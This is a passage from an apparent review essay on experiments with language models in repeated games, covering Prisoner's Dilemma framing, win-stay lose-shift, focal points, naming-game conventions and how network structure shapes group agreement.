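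### Removing the name and the action words

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) disguised the Prisoner's Dilemma one step at a time. Their first prompt named the game, called the actions Cooperate and Defect, and stated the equilibrium. They then removed the statement of the equilibrium, replaced the named game with a neutral task, doubled each payoff and added one, and renamed the actions Circle and Square. None of these changes affects which action has the higher payoff. Each model played 50 rounds against a copy of itself, and the table shows how often Player 1 cooperated.

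| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named, equilibrium stated | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Named, equilibrium not stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Neutral task, no name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No name, new payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| No name, new payoffs, Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

For the three larger models, the name made little difference, but the action words had a large effect. "Cooperate" and "Defect" could have triggered associations with the Prisoner's Dilemma and with advice to cooperate in it. Alternatively, the models may have a label preference for the word "cooperate", which would require no knowledge of games. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

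By contrast, the smallest model played the textbook equilibrium almost perfectly when the prompt named the game, but not when the prompt left the name out. A model reasoning from the payoffs would have played the same way under every description. This is good evidence that the smallest model's equilibrium play depended on recognising the game, although the rest of the description changed along with the name.

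The researchers also examined this model with a logit lens, which converts the computation at each layer into a provisional answer. The provisional answers favoured Defect for about the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of Cooperate then rose to 95% near the end and fell to 39% in the final layer. The late rise disappeared when the researchers replaced the action words with Circle and Square, but the pattern hardly changed when they removed the game's name. The lens results therefore don't explain the model's change in play, perhaps partly because these prompts differed in format from the ones used in the games.

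Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, also swapped the payoffs of "cooperate" and "defect" in a variant of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who cared only about payoffs would have switched words. Ong recorded the first move in 20 runs per condition with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo.

- When the prompt named the game, both models always chose "cooperate", in the standard version and the swapped one.
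- When the prompt left out the name but kept the prisoners and the action words, Mistral Nemo hardly changed. GPT-4o switched to "defect" in 70% of swapped games, but only 35% if it reasoned in writing first.
- When the choices were X and Y and the penalties were in dollars, both models usually picked whichever letter had the cooperative payoffs.

In the named games, both models cited tit-for-tat to explain their choice. This is the well-known strategy of cooperating first, then copying the other player's last move. That strategy fits the standard game but leads to the wrong option in the swapped game. A researcher who scored only the swapped game would have missed this, because "cooperate" had become the equilibrium move of the stage game.

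GPT-4o made a more revealing mistake while reasoning about an unnamed swapped game. It wrote that a lone defector goes free, as in the textbook version, although the prompt said the opposite. The model had filled in part of the game from memory. The study is small and its models are old, but in this example the model recognises a game, recalls part of it and acts on what it recalls.

Researchers now often disguise the game. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the prompts never mention prisoners, and the choices are labelled blue and yellow. Ong's results support this practice but suggest that it can fail, since GPT-4o still called one of the neutral letters "cooperation".

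### What models say and what they play

Asking a model why it made a move would be much simpler, but answers that cite the literature are hard to interpret. Ashery and colleagues asked for such explanations in the ultimatum game, in tests they describe as non-systematic. The literature contains both the selfish equilibrium and the usual even split, so a model could cite it to support either. A model could also choose an offer for another reason and then cite the literature to explain it.

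Comparing a model's advice with its own play is more informative. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) compares the two directly. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B write out a standard rule for choosing between options with uncertain rewards, calculate each option's value under the rule, and then choose. They scored the calculations and the choices separately, and they use the term "knowing–doing gap" for the model's failure to make the choice it has correctly worked out.

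In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between models' predictions and their simulations of 30 classic social experiments. They first asked models which way a change in the set-up would push the result, then had the models act as participants. The best model's predictions scored 0.847 for matching the direction of the human results, and its simulations scored 0.453.

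This is evidence against the idea that a model with knowledge of an experiment's outcome will reproduce it. It is weaker evidence that this knowledge doesn't affect individual agents' choices, because the score depends on how those choices combine. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which two players each pick 0 or 1 at random in the first round. In the second round, Player 1 repeats its choice, and Player 2 either copies Player 1 or picks the other number. Each player picks each number half the time in both cases, but their second-round choices always match in one case and never in the other.

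In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied games in which players lack some of the relevant information. The models' internal representations of the hidden facts were substantially more accurate than their statements about them. The models also used this information poorly, since acting optimally on it would have raised their payoffs in about 95% of games. A model that fails to name a game may therefore still have information about it, but may not use that information when it plays.

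## Repeating a choice that has just succeeded

A model that makes little use of what it knows about a game may still play well by following a simple rule. The naming-game agents' play was closest to win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats a choice after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Barrie and Törnberg suspect that the models took the win-stay half of this rule from their training text. But a player could also arrive at it from the payoffs, or by reacting to the last result without any theory.

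### What counts as a win

In the F/J game, a match is a win and a mismatch is a loss. A player who shifts after a loss can only switch to the letter its partner has just played.

In a two-letter game where matching wins, win-stay, lose-shift makes the same moves as copying the partner's last letter. Copying means repeating one's own letter after a match and switching after a mismatch. A model that ignored the points and copied its partner's last letter would therefore appear to respond to wins and losses.

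The two rules come apart in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where copying the other player's last move is tit-for-tat. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 3 points each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator it betrays gets 0. A match is no longer a good test of success, because two defectors match and earn only 1. The usual definition counts 3 and 5 as wins and 0 and 1 as losses:

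- After mutual cooperation (3 points), the player stays with cooperation.
- After being the only one to cooperate (0 points), it shifts to defection.
- After being the only one to defect (5 points), it stays with defection.
- After mutual defection (1 point), it shifts to cooperation.

The player therefore cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) programs the rule this way.

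The player's behaviour depends heavily on the cut-off between winning and losing. If 1 point counted as a win, the player would keep defecting after mutual defection. It would then cooperate only after mutual cooperation, so a single defection would end cooperation for good. This strategy is called grim trigger.

Studies differ in what they count as a success. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of models negotiate allocations over several rounds, and a round is void if together they claim too much. The paper measures win-stay (repeating a choice) after every round that was not void, and lose-shift (changing it) after every round that fell short of the best joint result. A valid round that fell short therefore counts towards both measures, and a pair with such a round cannot score 100% on both, because it cannot both repeat and change its choice.

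### When repeating pays

Suppose two players have just matched on F, and let p be the probability that the partner plays F again. As in a single round of the game, F is then worth 150p − 50 points on average and J is worth 100 − 150p. The difference is 300p − 150 points, so repeating F is better when p is above one half. This threshold would be the same for any payoffs that reward a match more than a mismatch. With ten letters, the threshold falls to one tenth if a partner who abandons F is equally likely to pick any of the other nine, because switching to one of them then produces a match with probability (1 − p)/9.

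A player can therefore repeat a successful choice without recalling any textbook game theory, using only the payoffs and a mild expectation that its partner will repeat its own choice.

The same calculation applies after a mismatch. If the partner is more likely than not to repeat its letter, a player does better by switching to that letter. But if both players switch, they mismatch again, and two fixed partners who followed this rule exactly would swap F and J forever.

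### What Llama 3.1 did after one result

Flint Ashery and colleagues measured how a Llama 3.1 agent chose between Q and M after a single interaction.

| Agent played | Partner played | Agent's next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Q | Q, 99.7% |
| M | M | M, 99.0% |
| Q | M | M, 95.1% |
| M | Q | Q, 99.5% |

Averaged over the two letters, the agent repeated its choice after a success 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time. The researchers say the other models behaved similarly after a success. Because there were only two letters, these figures fit copying the partner as well as win-stay, lose-shift.

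By the third interaction, neither rule fully described the agent's behaviour. After a success in the second interaction, it still repeated the letter at least 98.9% of the time, but its response to a failure depended on what had happened earlier.

| First interaction | Second interaction | Switched letter |
|---|---|---|
| Matched on Q | Played Q, partner played M | 93.6% |
| Matched on M | Played M, partner played Q | 84.1% |
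| Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | 84.8% |
| Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | 45.1% |

In all four cases the agent had seen its partners use each letter once, so counting their letters would have produced a tie. The agent usually chose the more recent letter, except in the last row, where it had failed with both letters and stayed with M more than half the time. A preference for M thus appeared in an agent that had shown no significant preference when its memory was empty.

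### A population that never agrees

These small departures from the rule matter because agents who followed it perfectly would only swap letters at each mismatch and never form a convention. For example, if 24 agents look back only one round, and 14 are about to play F and 10 are about to play J, the split stays at 14 to 10 however the agents are paired.

Of the 276 possible pairs, 136 would match, so the success rate stays at 49% and the average payoff at about 24 points, compared with the 25 that agents would earn by tossing coins.

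Noise can break the deadlock. If each agent switches after a mismatch with probability s, the split changes only when exactly one of the two switches, which has probability 2s(1 − s). At the measured switching rate of 97.3%, this happens in about one mismatch in 19. Each change is equally likely to add or remove an F player, so the number of F players moves up and down at random until it reaches 0 or 24.

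This process is slow. If agents always repeated a choice that had just succeeded, a group that started with a 14 to 10 split would need about 6,900 pairings on average to agree, or nearly 290 population rounds. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents agreed within about 15 rounds, even with ten letters to choose from. Noise of this size therefore can't explain how quickly they converged. A coin toss after every mismatch would cut the average to about 30 population rounds.

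A longer memory can work much faster, because it lets a small majority grow. Suppose each agent plays the letter it saw most often from its last five partners. If 58% of agents play F, as in a 14 to 10 split, five random partners will include an F majority about 65% of the time. Once 65% of agents play F, the figure rises to 77%, and then to 92%. An agent that copies only its last partner has a 58% chance of playing F next, so the majority doesn't grow. Flint Ashery and colleagues gave their agents a memory of five interactions, but the figures for the first three interactions can't show whether the model counted this way.

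Unequal treatment of the letters also produces a steady drift. When a Q player meets an M player, the expected change in the number of M players is the Q player's chance of switching minus the M player's. If each had failed in one earlier interaction and they now fail again, the expected change is 0.848 − 0.451, or about 0.40, so five such mismatches would add about two M players on average.

Flint Ashery and colleagues say that a convention can emerge without this bias, as it does among unbiased agents in the minimal naming game. But those agents delete names from a list, and the language models did not. In every two-letter test, all four models treated the letters unequally by the third interaction, so the experiment did not show how quickly agents without such a bias would agree.

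### Recovering strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma can distinguish win-stay, lose-shift from copying because the two rules choose different moves after a player defects alone and after both players defect. But those outcomes may be rare in an actual game. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided this problem by asking each model for its move after every possible outcome of the previous round. They used the payoffs given above, labelled the actions L and R, and asked each question 50 times. The table shows how often each model cooperated, with three standard rules for comparison.

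| Model or rule | First round | Both cooperated | Only the other defected | Only the model defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |
| *Win-stay, lose-shift* | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| *Tit-for-tat* | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
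| *Constant defection* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No model matched any of these three rules. GPT-4o instead played grim trigger exactly. Pal and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5 Pro's strategy as a random variant of win-stay, lose-shift, but the model returned to cooperation after mutual defection in only 21 of 50 trials, which is slightly closer to grim trigger.

Short additions to the prompt changed the models' strategies. When the researchers added the sentence "Play like a pro", Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated after a lone defection only 5 times out of 50, instead of all 50, which brought it close to win-stay, lose-shift. When they told the models to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five defected almost every time. Telling Claude Sonnet 4 to maximise its own points also made it defect every time, although the original prompt had already explained that its reward was its total points.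 The payoffs were the same throughout, so these models were not deriving their moves from the payoffs alone.

The payoffs did matter in another test, in which Pal and colleagues set mutual cooperation at 10 points, mutual defection at x, a lone defector's payoff at 10 + x and a lone cooperator's at 0. At x = 1, GPT-4o played almost perfect win-stay, lose-shift, returning to cooperation after mutual defection 47 times out of 50. At x = 2 it did so only 5 times, which made its play nearly grim trigger. Gemini 2.5 Pro's count fell more gradually, from 36 at x = 1 to 0 at x = 4. Both models behaved as if mutual defection counted as a loss only when it earned very few points. Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same strategy for every x from 0 to 9.

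Neither model's switching point follows from equilibrium theory. A player who defects once against win-stay, lose-shift gets 10 + x, then x in a round of mutual defection, after which both players can cooperate again. The total for those two rounds is 10 + 2x, compared with the 20 the player would have earned by cooperating. In an endless game, a single defection is profitable only when x is above 5, but both models had largely stopped using win-stay, lose-shift well before x reached that value.

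A drawback of asking about every outcome is that the model sees one round in isolation, whereas in a real game it may see the whole history. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) classified actual play instead. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20, played ten-round games against copies of themselves, which produced 24,000 ten-move records. A program compared each record with four rules. When no rule fitted exactly, a small neural network trained on simulated games picked the most similar one.

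| Rule assigned | Records | Share of all records | Of these, fitted this rule and no other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant cooperation | 11,312 | 47.1% | 23.6% |
| Constant defection | 7,439 | 31.0% | 35.6% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2,972 | 12.4% | 2.3% |
| Tit-for-tat | 2,277 | 9.5% | 5.4% |

Win-stay, lose-shift seems slightly more common than tit-for-tat, but 97.1% of the records with that label did not exactly fit any of the four rules. About 70 of the 24,000 records matched win-stay, lose-shift and no other rule, while players who tossed a coin for each choice would produce about 23 exact matches. Han and colleagues therefore treat the labels as a measure of resemblance and do not claim that the models follow these rules.

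The count may also miss players who would have shifted after a loss but never lost. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit constant cooperation, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift equally well. When Pal and colleagues had their five models play each other in games of at least ten rounds, every player cooperated every time, so the moves fit all three of these rules and grim trigger as well.

Han and colleagues also found that a model's own last move predicted its next one better than its partner's last move did. The prompts may partly explain this, because they told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. Qwen3, for instance, cooperated 7% of the time when told it was cooperative and 80% when told it was selfish. A player that strongly favours one move will mostly repeat it whether it wins or loses.

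### The same rule without an opponent

Bandit tasks, in which a player chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, show how models respond to wins and losses when there is nobody to coordinate with. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 a choice between two planets, X and Y, each with a 25% chance of containing gold. At temperature zero, the models followed only the win-stay half of the win-stay, lose-shift rule. They almost never switched after finding gold, but they also rarely switched after finding nothing: DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 did so 3% of the time and GPT-4.1 9%.

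Wang and colleagues regard this as harmful rigidity, although it did not reduce the amount of gold the models found when both planets were equally good. When one planet had gold 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models found gold in about 73 or 74 of 100 trials at their best settings. A player using strict win-stay, lose-shift would find gold in only 62.5 trials on average, because it would leave the better planet after every trial there without gold.

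Switching after one loss makes sense when a loss reliably signals that the better option has changed. In *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025), people and macaques did a task that always rewarded one option and never the other, and the two options periodically swapped roles. A single missing reward showed that a swap had happened, so win-stay, lose-shift was the best possible strategy. People typically made one error after each swap, while the macaques adjusted over several trials.

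Llama 3.1 switched after 97.3% of failures in the naming game, while the bandit players hardly switched at all. This may be because the models differ, or because the two games give different information after a failure. In the naming game with two letters, a player that fails to match can infer that the other letter would have won. In the bandit task, finding one planet empty gives the player no information about the other.

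Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, ran a task that comes close to testing this explanation. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose between two options 100 times and saw after each choice what the other option would have paid. In one version, on every trial exactly one of the two options paid, so a loss showed that the other would have won. When the models saw the history as an ordinary conversation, both models' choices matched win-stay, lose-shift 100% of the time. When every prompt contained a summary of all past trials, the figures were 87% and 88%. People's choices matched it 59% of the time.

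There was no other player in this task, so knowledge of coordination games can't explain why the models switched. This makes it more plausible that the naming-game agents also switched because of the information in their prompts, although they were different models. Following the last result was also a poor strategy for this task. One option gave 9 points half the time and the other gave 6 points just as often, so a player using this strategy would choose the better option only half the time.

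Another version shows that "win-stay, lose-shift" may be the wrong name for what the models were doing. One option always paid 0, and the other usually cost 1 point but occasionally paid 10. Horowitz and Plonsky counted only positive payoffs as wins, so under their rule a player should abandon the safe option every time it paid 0. Three of the four combinations of model and history format followed this rule in less than half of their choices. Instead, they chose whichever option had just paid more between 76% and 96% of the time. The exception was GPT-4o mini with a conversational history, which matched win-stay, lose-shift in 92% of its choices and chose the option that had just paid more in 56%.

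Models also commit early when they choose among other models. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents delegated each of 50 consecutive tasks to one of two peers. Most agents settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs that peer was the worse one.

The answer format may contribute to this rigidity. Wang and colleagues limited their models to a single token, so the models could not reason first about whether to try the other planet. Zhang (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, found that models that reasoned first explored about as much as people when the payoffs were stable, but chose what to explore less effectively than people when the payoffs kept changing.

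## Settling on the same option through shared preferences or interaction

A player can use win-stay, lose-shift only after at least one round. Copies of one model can choose the same option in the first round because they share label preferences, which requires no knowledge of game theory and no learning. But interaction can also bring a group to agreement when its members start with no preference. When a group settles on one option, experimenters therefore have to find out how much shared preferences and interaction each contributed.

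### Focal points

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes focal points with a salience function S, where S(e) measures how strongly equilibrium e stands out to a player. A focal point is an equilibrium e* with the highest salience, so S(e*) ≥ S(e) for every equilibrium e.

Suppose two players win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. If they choose at random, they win 1% of the time. If each instead names the number that stands out most to them, they win only when it is the same number for both. When two numbers stand out equally, such as 1 and 100, the players also need a shared way to break the tie.

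Two copies of a model with the same prompt have the same salience function, so they can coordinate more easily than two strangers. As in the F/J game, however, it is hard to distinguish a true focal point from a shared preference for a label.

The main experiment by Aharon and colleagues helps separate the two. They gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In the "pick" task, a player chose an option. In "guess", it tried to name a partner's choice, and in "coordinate", both players tried to choose the same option. The score is the probability that two randomly drawn players chose the same option, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and complete agreement on a question with five options scores 5.

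| City and instruction | People | Llama 70B models | Qwen 72B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People rarely matched when they chose for themselves, and the instruction to coordinate raised their scores by 0.7 to 1.0. The models already matched well when they had no reason to, and the instruction added at most 0.3 to their scores. Most of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from stored preferences, with perhaps a small contribution from thinking about the partner. They had no earlier play to learn from, so in-context learning from the history cannot explain it.

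The models' preference was partly for a position in the list. On a question about Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people who were trying to match mostly chose Florida, while the models almost always chose whichever option came first. The researchers shuffled the options, but used only three orders per question. If all runs shared those orders, players who always chose the first option would still match at least about a third of the time and score at least 1.6 on a five-option question.

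More reasoning didn't improve coordination. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option anyway, which doesn't help the two players match if the partner sees the options in a different order.

When models did respond to what the options meant, they often relied on different features than people did. When the options were the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many people chose 2000, but models frequently chose 1979 because it is the only prime. Differences like these make mixed groups of people and models worse at coordinating. In the Nottingham "coordinate" questions, mixing gpt-oss-120B's answers with people's lowered the score by 0.87.

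The models had some of the missing knowledge. People trying to match each other's choice from a set of times in the week picked Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When Aharon and colleagues told the models to choose as someone from Nottingham would, nearly all of them picked Saturday night, and their score rose to 4.74.

Aharon and colleagues' figures for the Llama and Qwen families don't support their claim that people clearly outperformed the models in Nottingham. The models were ahead in three of the four comparisons that involved a partner. The claim may hold for groups that mix model families, which agreed less than groups from a single family.

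The researchers also used the Bargaining Table, a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Two players each assign every disc on a 9-by-9 board to themselves or to the other player. If they agree about a disc, its owner gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. With k discs there are 2<sup>k</sup> equilibria, one for each way of dividing the discs without a dispute. When paired with recorded human choices, gpt-oss-120B played much like a program that gives each disc to the nearest player. The two players' combined payoff was about 61 when one of them was a model, compared with 51 for two people. The players chose only once, so this match must come from a stored preference for such divisions or from reasoning about the board, not from interaction.

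In one test, a model with no partner guessed where 65 lost hikers had ended up. Prompts that drew its attention to landmarks and likely routes improved its guesses, but only when the hiker had ended up near a feature that stood out on the map.

### Agreement on the first name in a list

The SILICA test suite includes a naming game much like the original, again with 24 agents and ten names. In the version that *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* describes first, every agent saw the names in the same order, whereas Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the list separately for each player.

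SILICA records a convention when at least 95% of the last 50 interactions match, so it cannot detect one before interaction 50. Six of the twelve models had a convention at interaction 50. Detailed records remain for five of them, and in all five the agents matched in all of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list. Random choices would match one time in ten. About 20 of the 24 agents would usually make their first move during those twenty interactions. An agent has nothing in memory on its first move, so these agents could not have learned the name from each other.

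The study first concluded that the models were recalling a convention instead of forming one. But models that tend to pick the first item in any list would produce the same result without any memory of the naming game. The software made this problem worse by substituting the first name whenever it couldn't read a model's reply.

To test this, the author gave each agent its own shuffled list and replaced unreadable replies with a random name. The five models that had agreed at once now needed 75 to 129 interactions, and Gemma 2, which had needed 130, now needed 250. All six still settled on the same name as before.

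The delay shows that instant agreement had depended on the lists being in the same order, and that without this cue the agents needed to interact to agree. This overturned the first conclusion, because agents that had simply remembered which name wins would have agreed just as quickly from shuffled lists. But the agents still settled on the same name, which shows that the models also had a stored preference for that label, separate from its position in the list.

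The groups needed little interaction to settle on the same option. A group that met the 95% rule at interaction 75 had been matching almost every time since interaction 26, when its members had each played about twice. Even the slowest of the five models needed fewer than seven interactions per agent to reach that point. By comparison, the minimal naming game, whose agents have no preferences, took a median of 2,076 interactions.

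The control also changed two things at once, so the random replacements may have caused some of the delay. Two models behaved differently from the rest. Qwen2.5 7B agreed in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as with the fixed list. R1-Distill, the only model tested that had special training in reasoning, agreed as fast as before but settled on E instead of A, so for this model the shared order had determined which name won.

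### Groups with preferences that their members lack

Shuffling cannot remove a preference that appears only after play begins. Flint Ashery and colleagues call it collective bias when agents start with no preference between two options but the group comes to favour one.

Their Llama 3.1 agents show how this can happen, because they responded unequally to mirror-image histories. After failing with both letters, they went back to M far more readily than to Q, which pushed the group towards M.

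A bias of this kind has to come from the model. If the model treated Q and M symmetrically after every possible history, swapping the letters would change nothing, and each would win half of the runs. So if a group of identical agents with empty memories favours M, the model must respond unequally to the two letters after at least some histories. Collective bias therefore reflects a stored preference that has no effect until the agents' interaction produces one of those histories.

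Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied it by extracting response tables from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. Each table lists a model's choice probabilities for all 1,365 memory states, including those with fewer than five interactions. They used eleven pairs of words, mostly ones that can trigger social stereotypes, and simulated 1,000 groups of 24 for each pair. With both Llama and GPT-4o, they found three kinds of collective bias:

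- **Amplified:** agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" at the start, and groups settled on it even more often than that lean would suggest.
- **Induced:** agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but most groups settled on "African".
- **Reversed:** agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay" at the start, but most groups settled on "gay".

Models respond unequally to these words, as expected given the words' meanings and associations, but a model's first choice is a poor guide to which word a group will favour. All four models chose between "her" and "his" in nearly the same way at the start, yet groups of QwQ and Phi-4 favoured "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama favoured "his".

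The bias also grew with group size. Above a certain size, one word won every run that reached agreement. This threshold was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more. A few chance matches can give either word a decisive lead in a small group, but they mostly cancel out in a large one, where the model's response table determines the result.

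Flint and colleagues explain this with a mean-field equation, which describes a group so large that chance no longer matters. Let x<sub>k</sub> be the fraction of agents in memory state k, and let P<sub>k</sub>(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i ends up in state k after meeting an agent in state j. Then:

dx<sub>k</sub>/dt = −x<sub>k</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> x<sub>i</sub> x<sub>j</sub> P<sub>k</sub>(i, j)

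The first term counts agents that leave state k because they have a new interaction to remember. The second adds up all the meetings that put an agent into state k.

If every agent remembers only one word, and the model always repeats that word, nothing changes. But this agreement may be unstable, meaning that a small disturbance grows until the group has left it. The researchers calculated the stability of agreement on each word, and the results show three ways in which a large group can behave:

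- For Llama, agreement on "African" is stable and agreement on "White" is not, so groups end up with "African".
- For GPT-4o, agreement on either word is stable. Large groups that start with empty memories still always reach "African", because their starting point lies in its basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead there.
- For Llama choosing between "less" and "more", neither agreement is stable, and large groups never settle.

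The Llama 3.1 groups that abandoned Q for M without any committed agents behaved as if agreement on Q were unstable.

### Agreement without rewards

A group can also agree by luck. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) removed the payoffs from the naming game. Copies of GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5 had to name an unspecified object using one of three meaningless strings, such as "vokhg", which appeared in a new order each time. In each pair, the speaker chose a label and only the listener added it to its memory. The groups still moved towards a single label, even though there was no right answer.

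Tanaka explains this with a simple model in which each agent holds a probability for every label. The speaker draws a label y at random from its own probabilities, and the listener moves its probabilities, x<sub>L</sub>, towards what it heard:

x<sub>L</sub>′ = (1 − α)x<sub>L</sub> + αy

α, which is at most 1, measures how strongly the listener adapts. If α is 0.2, a listener that gave a label a probability of 50% gives it 60% after hearing it, and is then more likely to pass it on. The listener thus treats the speaker's arbitrary choice as evidence. Tanaka calls this memetic drift, by analogy with the genetic drift that can spread a gene through a population by chance. Drift depends on each speaker sending a single, randomly chosen label. If speakers sent their full probabilities instead, a group of completely undecided agents would stay undecided forever.

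The model predicts that the number of interactions before agreement grows with the square of the group's size. Experiments with 2 to 32 agents came close to this prediction for both language models, although with only five runs for each group size.

A slight preference for one label affects which label a group settles on, especially if the group is large. If agents have a preference of strength h for one of two labels, a group of N agents settles on that label with a probability of about 1/(1 + e<sup>−Nh/α</sup>). Suppose h is 0.01, so that an undecided speaker uses the favoured label 50.25% of the time, and α is again 0.2. A group of 8 then settles on that label about 60% of the time, and a group of 800 almost always does. GPT-4o showed this pattern when choosing between "Dog" and "Cat". Groups of 8 varied in which label they settled on, but groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat".

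Interaction led the small groups to agree on an option by chance, while in the large groups it amplified a stored preference that would be hard to notice in any one agent. The agents had no wins or losses to respond to, so they cannot have been following win-stay, lose-shift. Recall is harder to rule out, because the prompt described both players as repeatedly choosing a label for the same thing, and a model might recognise that as a naming game.

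### Who meets whom, and how much they remember

In these naming games, any agent could meet any other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, instead gave each agent three fixed neighbours. They placed 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash in eight different networks, with a memory of 2, 5 or 10 interactions. In 2,000 test choices with an empty memory, the model chose each of the ten available letters about equally often, so the agents started with no strong shared favourite.

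Four of the networks were decentralised, with short paths between agents and little clustering. The other four had longer paths and tended to contain tight clusters. The researchers counted a group as settled when the number of letters in use had stopped changing much, even if the group was still using several.

| Network | Memory | Interactions before settling | Final share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
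| Decentralised | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralised | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Centralised or clustered | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Centralised or clustered | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

A longer memory made the decentralised groups settle more slowly and the clustered groups much faster. But the clustered groups kept more letters in use than the decentralised ones. Neighbours within a cluster reinforced each other's choice, and different clusters settled on different letters. Agents that linked separate parts of a network matched less often than others, probably because their neighbours used conflicting letters. Longer memories also left more letters in use in both kinds of network, perhaps because agents held on to outdated results.

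Every network used the same model and letters, so the differences between networks came from interaction. How each agent responded to its history still depended on the model. A rule of playing the letter that recent partners had used most fitted the agents' choices better than a rule of playing the letter that had earned the most. But the prompt came close to instructing this, since it told each agent to work out from the history which letter was most likely to succeed. Other models responded similarly when given 240 of the same histories. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini 95% of the time, and GPT-4o mini did so 94% of the time.

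*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* extends the question to groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, using the response tables from Flint and colleagues. Sparse networks usually slowed agreement, by a factor of up to twelve, but rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs in every network. For those combinations, the preferences in the model's table decided the outcome.

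Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When any agent could meet any other, groups of 100,000 always settled on "she" over "he", but when each agent had four fixed neighbours, they always settled on "he". The same change shifted the preference from "tall" to "short". With GPT-4o, agreement on either word is stable for every pair, so the pattern of contacts can affect which word the group settles on. These results depend on both the stored table and the interactions.

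The network of who meets whom can determine whether a group agrees at all. Groups of 1,000 or more Llama agents never settled on "young" or "old" when any agent could meet any other, but they agreed in every run when each agent had four fixed neighbours. When the researchers gave each agent new neighbours before every interaction, the groups never agreed. All three setups used the same response table, so agreement depended on the same agents meeting repeatedly.

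## Recalling an equilibrium or computing it from the payoffs

A naming game has no right answer for a model to remember, because every name has the same payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, the right answer is the equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random with a one-third chance of each move. A model could know this from its training text or work it out from the payoffs. An experimenter can change the payoffs to find out which.

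Suppose a win or loss between rock and paper is worth 3 points, while every other win or loss is still worth 1. The table shows Player 1's points, and Player 2 gets the negative of each value.

| | Player 2 plays rock | Player 2 plays paper | Player 2 plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays rock | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| Player 1 plays paper | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Player 1 plays scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

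Let r, p and s be the probabilities that Player 2 plays rock, paper and scissors. Player 1 can then expect, on average:

- from rock: s − 3p
- from paper: 3r − s
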